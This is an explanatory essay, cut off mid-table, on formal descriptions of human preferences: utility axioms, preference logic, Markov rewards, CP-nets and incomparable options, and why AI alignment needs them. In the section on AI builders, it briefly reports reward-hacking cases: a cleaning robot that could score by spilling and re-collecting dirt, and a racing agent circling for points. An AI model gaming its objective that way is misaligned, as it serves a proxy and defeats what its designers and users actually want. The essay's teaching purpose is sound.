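# Formal descriptions of human preferences, and which preferences are basic and which instrumental

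## What is a preference, and what would a precise description of one be?

A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks one thing above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, some moral philosophers use them to define what is good for people, and engineers now use them to set the aims of AI systems. These uses need more precision than everyday speech offers, so over the past century economists, logicians and computer scientists have developed several formal languages for describing preferences.

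Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. If she does so because she likes the taste of vegetables, her preference is basic, meaning that she wants them for their own sake (or, strictly, for their taste). If she dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy, her preference is instrumental, because it depends on what she believes vegetables lead to. An assistant, human or machine, that knows only that she prefers vegetables to ice cream can't tell whether to cook more vegetables or look for a healthier ice cream. The healthier ice cream might suit her if she eats for health, but finding it would be wasted effort if she eats for taste.

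### From a ranking to numbers

Nearly every formal account starts from a preference relation between pairs of options, written A ≽ B when the person ranks A at least as high as B. The person strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when both hold.

Theorists usually add two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out as the basic axioms of rational preference. Preferences are complete if, for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, meaning the person can compare any two options. They are transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. Both conditions are disputed, as claims about real people and as requirements of rationality, but they make it possible to represent preferences with numbers.

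If Alice ranks vegetables above soup and soup above ice cream, we can score each option by counting the options she ranks no higher than it, including itself. Vegetables get 3, soup 2 and ice cream 1. These scores form a utility function, meaning that one option has a higher number than another exactly when Alice prefers it, and options she ranks equally get equal numbers. This method works for any finite set of options as long as the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking that lacks either property has no utility function of this kind, because any two numbers can be compared and their order is transitive.

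The scores represent only the order of a person's preferences. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a drinker who ranks tea over coffee over milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 describe this ranking correctly, and so do 100, 0 and −8, but the second set doesn't mean that the drinker likes tea much more than coffee. Averaging such scores is also a mistake. A coin flip between options scored 2 and 4 has an average of 3, and one between options scored 0 and 5 has an average of 2.5, so the first looks better. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four options but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now looks better even though the person's preferences haven't changed.

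Early in the twentieth century, the economist Vilfredo Pareto and others concluded that utility was only a ranking of options, since choices revealed nothing more. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, saw that choices under risk reveal much more than a ranking. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944, and it became the standard one.

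Their method uses lotteries. Alice chooses between soup for certain and a ticket that gives her vegetables with probability *p* and ice cream otherwise. She takes the ticket when *p* is high and the soup when *p* is low, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is 3/4, and we set the utility of ice cream at 0 and of vegetables at 1, then the utility of soup must equal the ticket's expected utility, which is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

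The end points are still arbitrary. If ice cream had been 1 and vegetables 5, soup would have been 4. But on both scales, the step from ice cream to soup is three times the step from soup to vegetables, which a ranking alone would not show. Schwarz compares this with temperature. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, so 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Only ratios of differences between temperatures are meaningful on these scales.

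All this takes for granted that Alice judges a lottery by its average utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what her preferences must be like for that to be true. Let the options now include lotteries, and lotteries whose prizes are lotteries, and write *p*A + (1−*p*)C for a ticket that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. Besides completeness and transitivity, they need two axioms:

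- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some *p* between 0 and 1, *p*A + (1−*p*)C ∼ B.
- Independence: for any C and any *p* above 0, A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1−*p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1−*p*)C.

Continuity means that a middling option always has an exact match among the gambles between something better and something worse. Independence means that mixing the same third prize into two options, with the same probability, leaves their order alone. The theorem is that preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* on the outcomes such that

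L ≽ M exactly when Σ *p*ₖ *u*(Oₖ) ≥ Σ *q*ₖ *u*(Oₖ),

where *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the probabilities that L and M give to outcome Oₖ. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof follows the soup example. It assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. By Continuity, each outcome in between is exactly as good as some chance of the best one, and that chance is its utility. By Independence, we can then replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble, until only a single chance of the best outcome is left. For instance, a fair coin flip between soup and ice cream is equivalent to a 3/8 chance of vegetables. If Alice satisfies the axioms, she must therefore turn down the coin flip for a ticket that gives a 2/5 chance of vegetables and ice cream otherwise. Real people often violate Independence in particular, so the theorem is a more reliable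 guide to what consistency requires than to what people will do.

Utilities of this kind cannot be compared across people. You and Alice might both be indifferent between the same soup and the same ticket, even though she loves vegetables and you find them only the least bad option.

The other limit is that the assistant can't tell from Alice's ranking why she prefers vegetables to ice cream. She might eat for taste and get utility 1 from vegetables and 0 from ice cream. Or she might care only about being well next year, give that a utility of 1, and believe that vegetables make it 90 per cent likely and ice cream 60 per cent. She ranks vegetables first in both cases, but the outcome she cares about is the meal in the first and the state of her body in the second. Schwarz reserves the term "intrinsic utility function" for numbers attached to everything the agent ultimately cares about. In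 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave axioms under which a person's preferences among acts fix both her probabilities and her utilities, but his method can't tell the two cases apart by itself because somebody must first draw up the list of outcomes.

### What a formal language adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses a sentence like "Alice would rather have a dog than a cat" to show how much ordinary speech leaves open. The sentence may mean she prefers a dog and no cat to a cat and no dog. If she already has a cat, it may mean she would like a dog as well. If she already has a dog, it may mean she would rather not add a cat.

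A formal, or regimented, language removes this imprecision by fixing the objects of comparison, the relations that can hold between them, and the rules for what follows from what. The objects are usually a set of mutually exclusive alternatives, so "dog and cat" and "dog, no cat" are separate entries. The relations are the ones defined above. Ordinary speech most plainly lacks such rules, which logicians began to supply in the 1950s.

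Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) added symbols for "better than" and "equally as good as" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not", along with axioms and rules of inference for deriving theorems. Halldén built separate theories for two senses of "equally good" that people tend to blur in speech. In the first, neither thing is better than the other. In the second, the two are interchangeable, so that whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. Someone who can't decide between two jobs finds them equally good in the first sense, but may well not find them so in the second.

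Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* followed in 1963. In it, "*p* is better than *q*" always compares *p* without *q* to *q* without *p*, which settles the case of the dog and the cat. Von Wright also required a preference to hold whatever else is the case, as long as everything else is the same on both sides. The principles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) presents them, are enough for small proofs. Suppose Alice would rather eat vegetables tonight than not, and would rather not eat ice cream tonight than eat it. Her preference for vegetables holds whatever else is the case, so she prefers eating vegetables without ice cream to eating neither. Her preference against ice cream also holds whatever else is the case, so she prefers eating neither to eating ice cream without vegetables. By transitivity, she prefers vegetables without ice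 cream to ice cream without vegetables, which is what "vegetables are better than ice cream" means in this language.

The conclusion is unsurprising, but the proof shows what it depends on. If Alice wants vegetables only in winter, then in von Wright's sense she does not prefer eating them to not eating them, so the argument does not apply to her. Logicians still dispute many of the proposed laws. Von Wright also distinguished intrinsic preferences, which rest on a person's taste, from extrinsic preferences, which the person can support with a reason. This distinction is close to the one between the two explanations of Alice's choice, but a logic of "better" cannot express it without a symbol for reasons.

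### Preferences over time

A ranking of single meals leaves out their effects on Alice's health, which take years. Computer scientists describe such cases with states, which are situations a person or machine can be in, and actions, which lead from one state to the next. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A reward function gives each state (or each action in a state) a number for what it is worth in itself. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The total discounted reward along a trajectory is its return.

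The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onwards. Say Alice shops on Monday, eats vegetables on Tuesday and is healthy on Wednesday, where for simplicity the story stops. She finds shopping a nuisance (reward −1), is neutral about eating vegetables (0) and cares a great deal about health (10). Let γ be 0.9. Working backwards, each state's value is its own reward plus 0.9 times the value of the next state:

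| State | Reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 10 |
| Eating vegetables | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Shopping | −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 |

Shopping has a negative reward and a high value. Suppose the shop is out of vegetables half the time, and nothing good or bad follows on those days. The value of shopping drops to −1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 3.05, but its reward stays at −1. Reward depends only on what Alice wants, while value also depends on how the world works and what she will do next. In this language, it is therefore natural to express basic preferences as rewards, and instrumental preferences show up in value.

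The distinction matters when learning rewards from people. A common method is to show a person two partial trajectories, which are short clips of behaviour, and ask which is better. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note that earlier models assumed the answer depends on measures such as the partial return, the reward collected inside the clip. For Alice's Monday and Tuesday, the partial return is −1. They instead consider a model where the person adds an estimate of what comes afterwards, which brings the clip's value back up to 7.1. What we can infer about Alice from her answer depends on which model fits.

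Reward functions also make an assumption that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not. The theorem allows any number to be assigned to a whole trajectory, while a reward function requires that number to be a discounted sum of contributions that each depend only on the current step. The preferences of someone who likes ice cream but not two days running don't fit this form unless the description of each state includes what she ate the day before. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training AI systems from people's judgements, Nathan Lambert warns that "value" has two meanings. In this technical sense it is an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of ethics it is a moral principle, and papers in the field do not always distinguish the two.

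### Choice, attitude or considered judgement

This notation does not specify what ≽ stands for in an actual person, and writers on preference have used it to mean at least three things.

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, Alice ranks A at least as high as B if she chooses A from some menu that also contains B. This definition is appealing because it rests on things an observer can see. It also makes completeness nearly automatic, since Alice has to end up with something when faced with a menu. But it gives the two Alices identical preferences on every menu from which they pick the same dish. People also seem to have preferences about things they can't choose, such as winning a lottery they have already entered.

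According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists think of a preference as a mental attitude, a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, which explains choices but is distinct from them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman supports this view by pointing to the role of belief. Picking one sweet over another may express a simple liking, but picking a university course depends on what the student thinks it will lead to, and a record of choices alone doesn't separate the belief from the liking. The view that preferences are simply choices still has defenders. Johanna Thoma and Kate Vredenburgh have both argued that economists, for their own purposes, often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unexamined. That seems right for predicting the demand for ice cream, but it is not much help to an assistant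 trying to serve a particular person.

On a third reading, a person's real preferences are the ones she would have after careful thought. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, they are what she would prefer after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over a certain ice cream because she thinks the ice cream is full of sugar, when it contains none. Her choices and her present attitude both favour the vegetables, but her considered judgement might favour the ice cream. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that there is no easy way to work out anyone's ideally considered preferences. It seems a good assistant ought to serve these preferences, but an assistant that guesses them wrong overrules Alice while claiming to act on her behalf.

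### Why builders of AI systems came to need this

For a long time programmers wrote the objective down, and the results were often bad. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, recall the textbook example of a cleaning robot that is scored on how much dirt it picks up, and so could score very well by spilling dirt and collecting it again. In a boat-racing game, a program trained to maximise its score drove in circles gathering points and never finished the race. In both cases the designers rewarded something that usually accompanies what they wanted. Critch and Krueger compare the designer to a chief executive who asks an employee to help raise profits. The executive assumes that the employee will not hack a competitor's bank account, and she could never list all her other assumptions.

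Preference learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from her words and behaviour, works poorly without some model of her beliefs. Critch and Krueger describe a doctor who prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient. An observer who assumes that the doctor knows about the allergy must conclude that she wants to harm the patient, when it is more likely that nobody told her about it.

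Language models made the need more pressing, because much of what people ask of them has no correct answer to score. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Two models each wrote one, and readers can only say which they like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model that gives every text a single number, and train the language model to score highly. The method's theoretical justification is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. But in *Lecture 8*, part of the teaching slides for the book, Lambert writes that "essentially none" of the theorem's conditions hold in this setting, since people's preferences drift while they are labelling and shift with context and framing.

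Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), find that the preference-based approach dominates both the theory and the practice of aligning AI with human values, often under the names "reward" or "utility". They see its appeal, since "human values" is a notoriously imprecise phrase and a preference at least looks measurable. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that the approach tends to come with the assumption that a machine which matches people's preferences thereby matches their values. But when a reader picks one of two goldfish poems, the reward model receives only the poems and her choice, without her reason for it, which may have been that she wanted a laugh or something to read to a child at bedtime.

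## What are human preferences about?

Writing a person's preference as A ≽ B requires deciding what kind of thing A and B stand for. When a reader picks a poem about a goldfish to get a child to sleep, the record shows only a ranking of texts, but she is ranking ways the evening could go. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried several answers, and each makes some ordinary preferences easy to write down and leaves others out.

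### Goods, gambles and facts

Economists usually describe preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, which are lists of amounts, such as two loaves and a litre of milk. This notation exactly fits a shopper's preference for that bundle over one loaf and three litres. It works less well when the value of goods depends on how they are used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives the example of a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Which one a person prefers depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. Some economists have tried to solve this with "household production functions", formulas for what a household makes from the goods it buys, but these are very hard to determine. Bundles also don't cover things other than goods, such as a neighbour's recovery from illness, which most people would prefer to his getting worse.

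In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences rank lotteries over outcomes. Such a ranking can capture the preference of a traveller who would rather take a slow train that always arrives than a fast one that fails one day in ten. But suppose a parent with one sweet and two children is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, and would rather toss a coin than do either. The economist Peter Diamond raised a case of this kind in 1967. The theorem's independence axiom rules out her preference, because it implies that an even chance of two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either one. The parent cares about how she allots the sweet, and a list of outcomes that records only who ate it leaves that out.

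The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), took the objects of preference to be propositions, meaning claims that can be true or false. A person can then prefer that it rain on Sunday, that her neighbour recover, or that the sweet go to a child by a fair draw. Beliefs are also about propositions, so belief and preference have the same objects. Jeffrey scored a proposition by averaging the values of the ways it could be true, weighting each by its probability given that the proposition is true. Suppose "I take the job" would mean a kind boss (value 10) with probability 0.7 and a cruel one (value −5) with probability 0.3. Its score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5.

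Propositions can't capture a preference that depends on wording, because logicians usually treat logically equivalent sentences as expressing the same proposition. A patient might accept an operation when she hears that 90 in 100 patients survive it, but refuse when she hears that 10 in 100 die. On Jeffrey's account, she would be ranking a proposition above itself. Excluding such preferences may be a virtue of the account, but somebody trying to help her still has to decide which answer to follow.

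### Other things equal

People usually state their preferences incompletely. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were shopping for furniture that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only that a round table is better than a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price. Philosophers call this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") preference. It is close to the sense of "better" that von Wright built into his logic.

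Such statements are easy to make, and a few of them can determine many preferences between outcomes. Boutilier and colleagues collect them in a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each feature of an outcome, the person names the other features that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the feature's possible values for each combination of values of those other features. Each ranking applies when everything else about the outcomes is equal.

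Their example is a dinner of soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. With fish soup she prefers white wine, and with vegetable soup she prefers red. These statements are enough to rank all four dinners, from best to worst:

1. fish soup with white wine
2. fish soup with red wine
3. vegetable soup with red wine
4. vegetable soup with white wine

The wine preferences rank dinner 1 above dinner 2 and dinner 3 above dinner 4. Dinners 2 and 3 differ only in the soup, so the soup preference ranks 2 above 3. The wrong soup is therefore worse than the wrong wine, although the diner never stated this. In any CP-net, a feature that others depend on takes priority over them.

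The method requires far fewer questions than ranking every outcome. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible outcomes, but if the preference about each feature depends on at most two others, the person has to make at most 40 choices between yes and no. Finding the best outcome is also quick, because a program can go through the features in order and give each its preferred value given those already set. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. A physician states once how the scans and notes should appear together, and when a reader opens one item, the program rearranges the others to fit the physician's preferences as well as it can given that choice.

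But preferences stated "other things equal" leave out trade-offs. Suppose the diner also prefers cake to fruit, whatever the soup. Fish soup with cake is then best and vegetable soup with fruit is worst, but these preferences don't determine how she ranks fish soup with fruit against vegetable soup with cake. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, adds numbers to describe such trade-offs. If someone repainting a house says that colour is five times as important as price, McGeachie takes this to mean that her utility rises five times as fast with an improvement in colour as with an improvement in price.

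Indifference can make the network inconsistent. Suppose the diner doesn't care which soup she gets as long as the wine matches it. If she enters "indifferent" for soup and keeps her wine preferences, fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red. Fish soup with red is as good as vegetable soup with red, which is better than vegetable soup with white, which is as good as fish soup with white. So fish soup with white wine is better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating soup and wine as a single feature with four values. This works, but the diner then has to rank whole pairs, which the network was meant to avoid.

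### Moments

Reward functions score single moments, so they can easily express that someone would rather be warm than cold at any given time. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received at each step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this by separating what a designer wants from the reward she uses to convey it. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. The designer might have in mind a set of acceptable policies (a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each of the three, Abel and colleagues prove that there are cases no Markov reward can express. One example is an agent on a grid that should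 always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

Alice has a wish of this kind if she wants to cook on one day of the weekend and eat out on the other, and doesn't mind which. If cooking and eating out are worth *a* and *b* on Saturday, and *c* and *d* on Sunday, then the two weekends she likes are worth *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two she dislikes are worth *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs add up to the same total, so whatever the four numbers are, at least one weekend she dislikes scores as high as one she likes.

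Abel and colleagues tested how common such cases are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. They checked each set with an algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In nearly every condition, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in such small environments don't show how often human wishes have this form, but they show that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples.

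If the designer wants exactly one policy, some reward always expresses it. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) construct one by assigning a reward of +1 to the action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other. This is not much help, since the designer must already know the right action in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that learning systems seldom find the best policy in a complicated environment, so a useful reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

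Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility *u* for every history. The hypothesis is then trivially true if rewards may depend on the entire past, because we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which it changes *u*. For a reward that depends only on the current step, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. With it, the utility of a history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h* is

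*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. Now put the same step in front of two different continuations. The difference in utility between them shrinks by the factor γ(*t*), or stays the same, but it cannot change sign. So what happens first can weaken a person's preference about what comes next, but can't reverse it. Alice's weekend breaks this rule, because she wants to eat out on Sunday if she cooked on Saturday and to cook if she didn't.

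Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that people violate the older axioms in many experiments. They reply that a person's goals are distinct from how she pursues them, and they assume that the goals can be put in rational form. This is a large assumption when a system has to learn those goals from her behaviour.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to represent with rewards. Many people would take £900,000 for certain over an even chance of £2,000,000. Expected utility theory represents this preference by letting utility rise more slowly as the sums get larger. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards can't do the same if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. Under that condition, two reward functions that rank all trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only in zero and unit, so one's return can't be, for example, the logarithm of the other's. Intuitively,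 whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the person has already collected, which the current step doesn't show.

Other formal languages fill some of these gaps. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several reward signals together can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For Alice's weekend, one signal could count meals cooked and another meals eaten out, and she could ask for at least one of each. Linear temporal logic, with formulas such as "eventually A" or "never B", can also express some orderings that Markov rewards can't. But according to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Markov rewards can also express some orderings that this logic can't. Without randomness, a formula is either satisfied or not, so it can only sort policies into two groups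 and can't rank three.

### Whole histories

There is good evidence that people care about the shape of a sequence as well as its parts. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, offered 95 Harvard undergraduates a hypothetical free dinner, and 86 per cent preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of those who did, 80 per cent wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the same students were offered both dinners, a month apart, 57 per cent put the Greek dinner first.

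No discounted sum fits both answers. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights on the two months. Wanting the French dinner sooner means that *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂. Wanting the Greek dinner first, and so the better French dinner second, means that *w*₂ is greater than *w*₁. Since 80 per cent of these students gave the first answer and 57 per cent the second, at least 37 per cent must have given both.

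Loewenstein and Prelec also asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule one weekend with an abrasive aunt and another with former colleagues they liked. When the weekends were consecutive, 90 per cent put the aunt first. When they were 26 weeks apart, only 52 per cent did. When both were half a year away but consecutive, 83 per cent did. Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two visits to magnets, which interact strongly only at close range. Because the visitors split almost evenly when the weekends were 26 weeks apart, only a sizeable minority can have shown the full pattern. At least 18 of the 48 must have put the aunt first when the visits were close together and the colleagues first when they were far apart.

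People may prefer to save the best for last because, among other proposed reasons, they enjoy looking forward to it or judge each event against the one before. A reward assigned to each dinner separately can't represent such comparisons, but a ranking of whole histories can, because "Greek, then French" and "French, then Greek" are separate entries that a person can put in either order.

Even a complete history leaves out what could have happened and didn't, and people can have preferences about that too. A woman who moves abroad may want to be able to go home even if she never does. She prefers an open border to a closed one, even if the events of her life would be the same either way. Skalse and Abate call such wishes modal, and their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". In any one known environment, a designer can penalise the states from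 which there is no way back. But no ordinary reward function expresses the wish in every environment, so the designer has to identify those states again whenever the environment changes. Some safety researchers want to give machines this kind of instruction, because a system that keeps its way back open is less likely to do irreversible damage.

### How finely to divide outcomes

Describing the objects in more detail fixes most of these failures. If "Sunday after cooking" and "Sunday after eating out" are different states, a reward function can express Alice's weekend. If "the daughter gets the sweet" and "the daughter gets the sweet by a fair draw" are different outcomes, the parent no longer violates Independence. The problem is that any preferences can be made to fit this way.

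In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. And he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. But Maurice can reply that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is different from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If these are separate options, his preferences form a ranking without a cycle, from most to least preferred: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

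Anyone can make this reply about any choices. If each outcome includes the menu it came from, choices between different pairs of options never share an outcome, so they can't form a cycle. A theory that says people have transitive preferences then predicts nothing about what they will do. The reward hypothesis is trivially true for the same reason when rewards can depend on the entire past. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home, which most people eat on most nights anyway, so apparently the only change was a reminder that the choice was between sequences. One could still call the students consistent by counting "a dinner chosen after a reminder" as a separate kind of dinner, but few of them would say they cared about that.

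Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether it is reasonable to mind cowardice. I don't see how a purely formal theory could settle that. Broome argues that it can't, and that anyone who wants the axioms to constrain preferences must therefore accept that some preferences are unreasonable in themselves. Someone who chooses the list of states for a learning system is thus already judging what people could sensibly care about. Making the list longer to be safe gives the system more to learn, since it must learn about each added distinction.

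### Things in the person's own picture of the world

Alice wants her friend to be fond of her, not just to act fond, even if she would never find out the difference. Suppose he is sincere in one possible life and pretends perfectly in another. Alice strongly prefers the first, but everything she sees, hears and does is the same in both, so a ranking of histories of her observations and actions can't express her preference.

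John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues that the things people value are mostly latent variables, meaning things they infer rather than observe directly. The eyes receive only light, so people have to infer trees, cars and other people's feelings. A person may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. She may also value things that don't exist. If she wants ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are, it is unclear what a helper should do.

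Such preferences are easy to misread. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When a picture shows a news broadcast with mass graves, she ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because she would have to foresee their consequences and may have no concept of some of the actions. A medieval farmer, for example, had no concept of genetic engineering and so had no preferences about it as such.

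The helper therefore has to find whatever in its own model of the world corresponds to the things in her model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem and describes it as a dilemma. If the helper plans with her model, it inherits her mistakes about how the world works, but "fond of me" may not be defined in its own.

The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to entities in its ontology, the set of things it takes the world to contain. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the old goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan towards it until it has settled what the goal now means. People have been through such changes too. A physician who wanted to balance a patient's humours, and then learned that there are no humours, could fall back on wanting the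 patient to be well. Someone who wanted ghosts to be happy, and then stopped believing in ghosts, has no such obvious substitute.

Wentworth is more hopeful about many other cases than about ghosts. Trees form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tells you about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could work out what "tree" refers to. The same reasoning gives some hope of identifying the friend's affection, since sincere friends and pretenders usually behave differently when Alice is ill or out of the room. But the essay gives no method for finding these matches, and a method that relied on behaviour would miss a perfect pretender.

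### Preferences about preferences, and about other people

Some preferences are about other preferences. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Jeffrey later showed that these wants don't contradict each other if preferences are between propositions. A smoker can consistently prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer being someone who prefers abstaining to being someone who prefers smoking, because the two preferences compare different pairs of propositions.

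This is harder to express with rewards on states, because the reward function represents the smoker's tastes and is not itself one of the states it scores. We could add her cravings to the description of each state and give a higher reward to states without them. But a system that maximised this reward could do so by changing what she wants. The smoker might welcome that, but someone who is only slightly embarrassed by her love of pop songs probably would not, and the notation is the same in both cases.

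Preferences about other people's lives raise a similar problem. Alice may want her sister to have something that Alice considers good for her, such as piano lessons, and then the object is an ordinary fact about the sister. But if Alice wants her sister to get whatever the sister prefers, Alice's ranking contains her sister's. When the concern is mutual, each ranking contains the other. Suppose Alice's own affairs are worth 4 to her and her sister's are worth 2 to the sister, and each adds half of the other's total utility to her own. Then

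*u*(Alice) = 4 + ½ × *u*(sister) and *u*(sister) = 2 + ½ × *u*(Alice),

which gives 6⅔ for Alice and 5⅓ for her sister. If each counted the other's utility in full, the equations would have no solution. And the whole calculation assumes that the sisters' utilities share a scale, which the von Neumann-Morgenstern method does not provide.

Alice may also care about people she will never meet. Wentworth points out that if nothing she does affects them, her choices can't reveal how much their happiness matters to her. Someone who wanted to know would have to ask her.

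## Do human preferences fit on a single scale?

Describing Alice with a single utility function assumes that she can rank every pair of options and that her rankings never run in a circle. Both assumptions hold when she chooses between vegetables and ice cream, but one or both often fail when she chooses between careers, or between money and safety.

### Careers and small improvements

The philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and to whom neither career seems better. If the two careers were equally good for her, a legal career with slightly more pay would have to be better than the musical one, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. Many people in her position would say that the extra pay doesn't make the legal career better than the musical one. If they are right, the original two careers are not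 equally good, even though neither is better. Raz's example dates from 1986, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce had published a version of this "small-improvement argument" in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

The argument also gives a practical test for telling indifference from a gap in preferences. If Alice is indifferent between two hotels, a free breakfast at one of them should make her prefer that one. If she still can't choose, she has a gap in her preferences.

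Not everyone accepts that there are such gaps. Some philosophers think that one career is better or that the two are exactly equal, and that the person just doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, say that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so it may be neither true nor false that law would be better for her. Ruth Chang agrees that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a bad one, each slightly less creative than the last. Mozart is clearly more creative than the bad sculptor. A small step along one dimension shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Chang calls such pairs "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

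The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sorts gaps in a person's ranking by how they could close, which matters to an assistant. Alice may have a ranking that she hasn't worked out yet, which information or reflection will reveal. She may be able to settle the question in several ways, so that the assistant's questions partly determine her answer. Or nothing may settle it, as when someone has to say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids or the giant panda. Guessing Alice's ranking makes sense only in the first case, because in the other two she doesn't have one.

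If Alice must rank every pair of options, her small-improvement judgements make her ranking circular. "Neither is better" then means that law and music are equally good, and "the raise doesn't make law better than music" means that music is at least as good as the better-paid law job. But the better-paid law job is better than the original law job, which is as good as music. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, suggest that arguments of this kind threaten rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete.

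### Several functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent gaps exactly. The rule is that Alice ranks one option at least as high as another only if every function in the set does. Suppose she has two functions, one of which might reflect how much freedom a career offers and the other how much security:

| Career | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 3 | 6 |
| Law with a raise | 4 | 7 |
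| Music | 6 | 3 |

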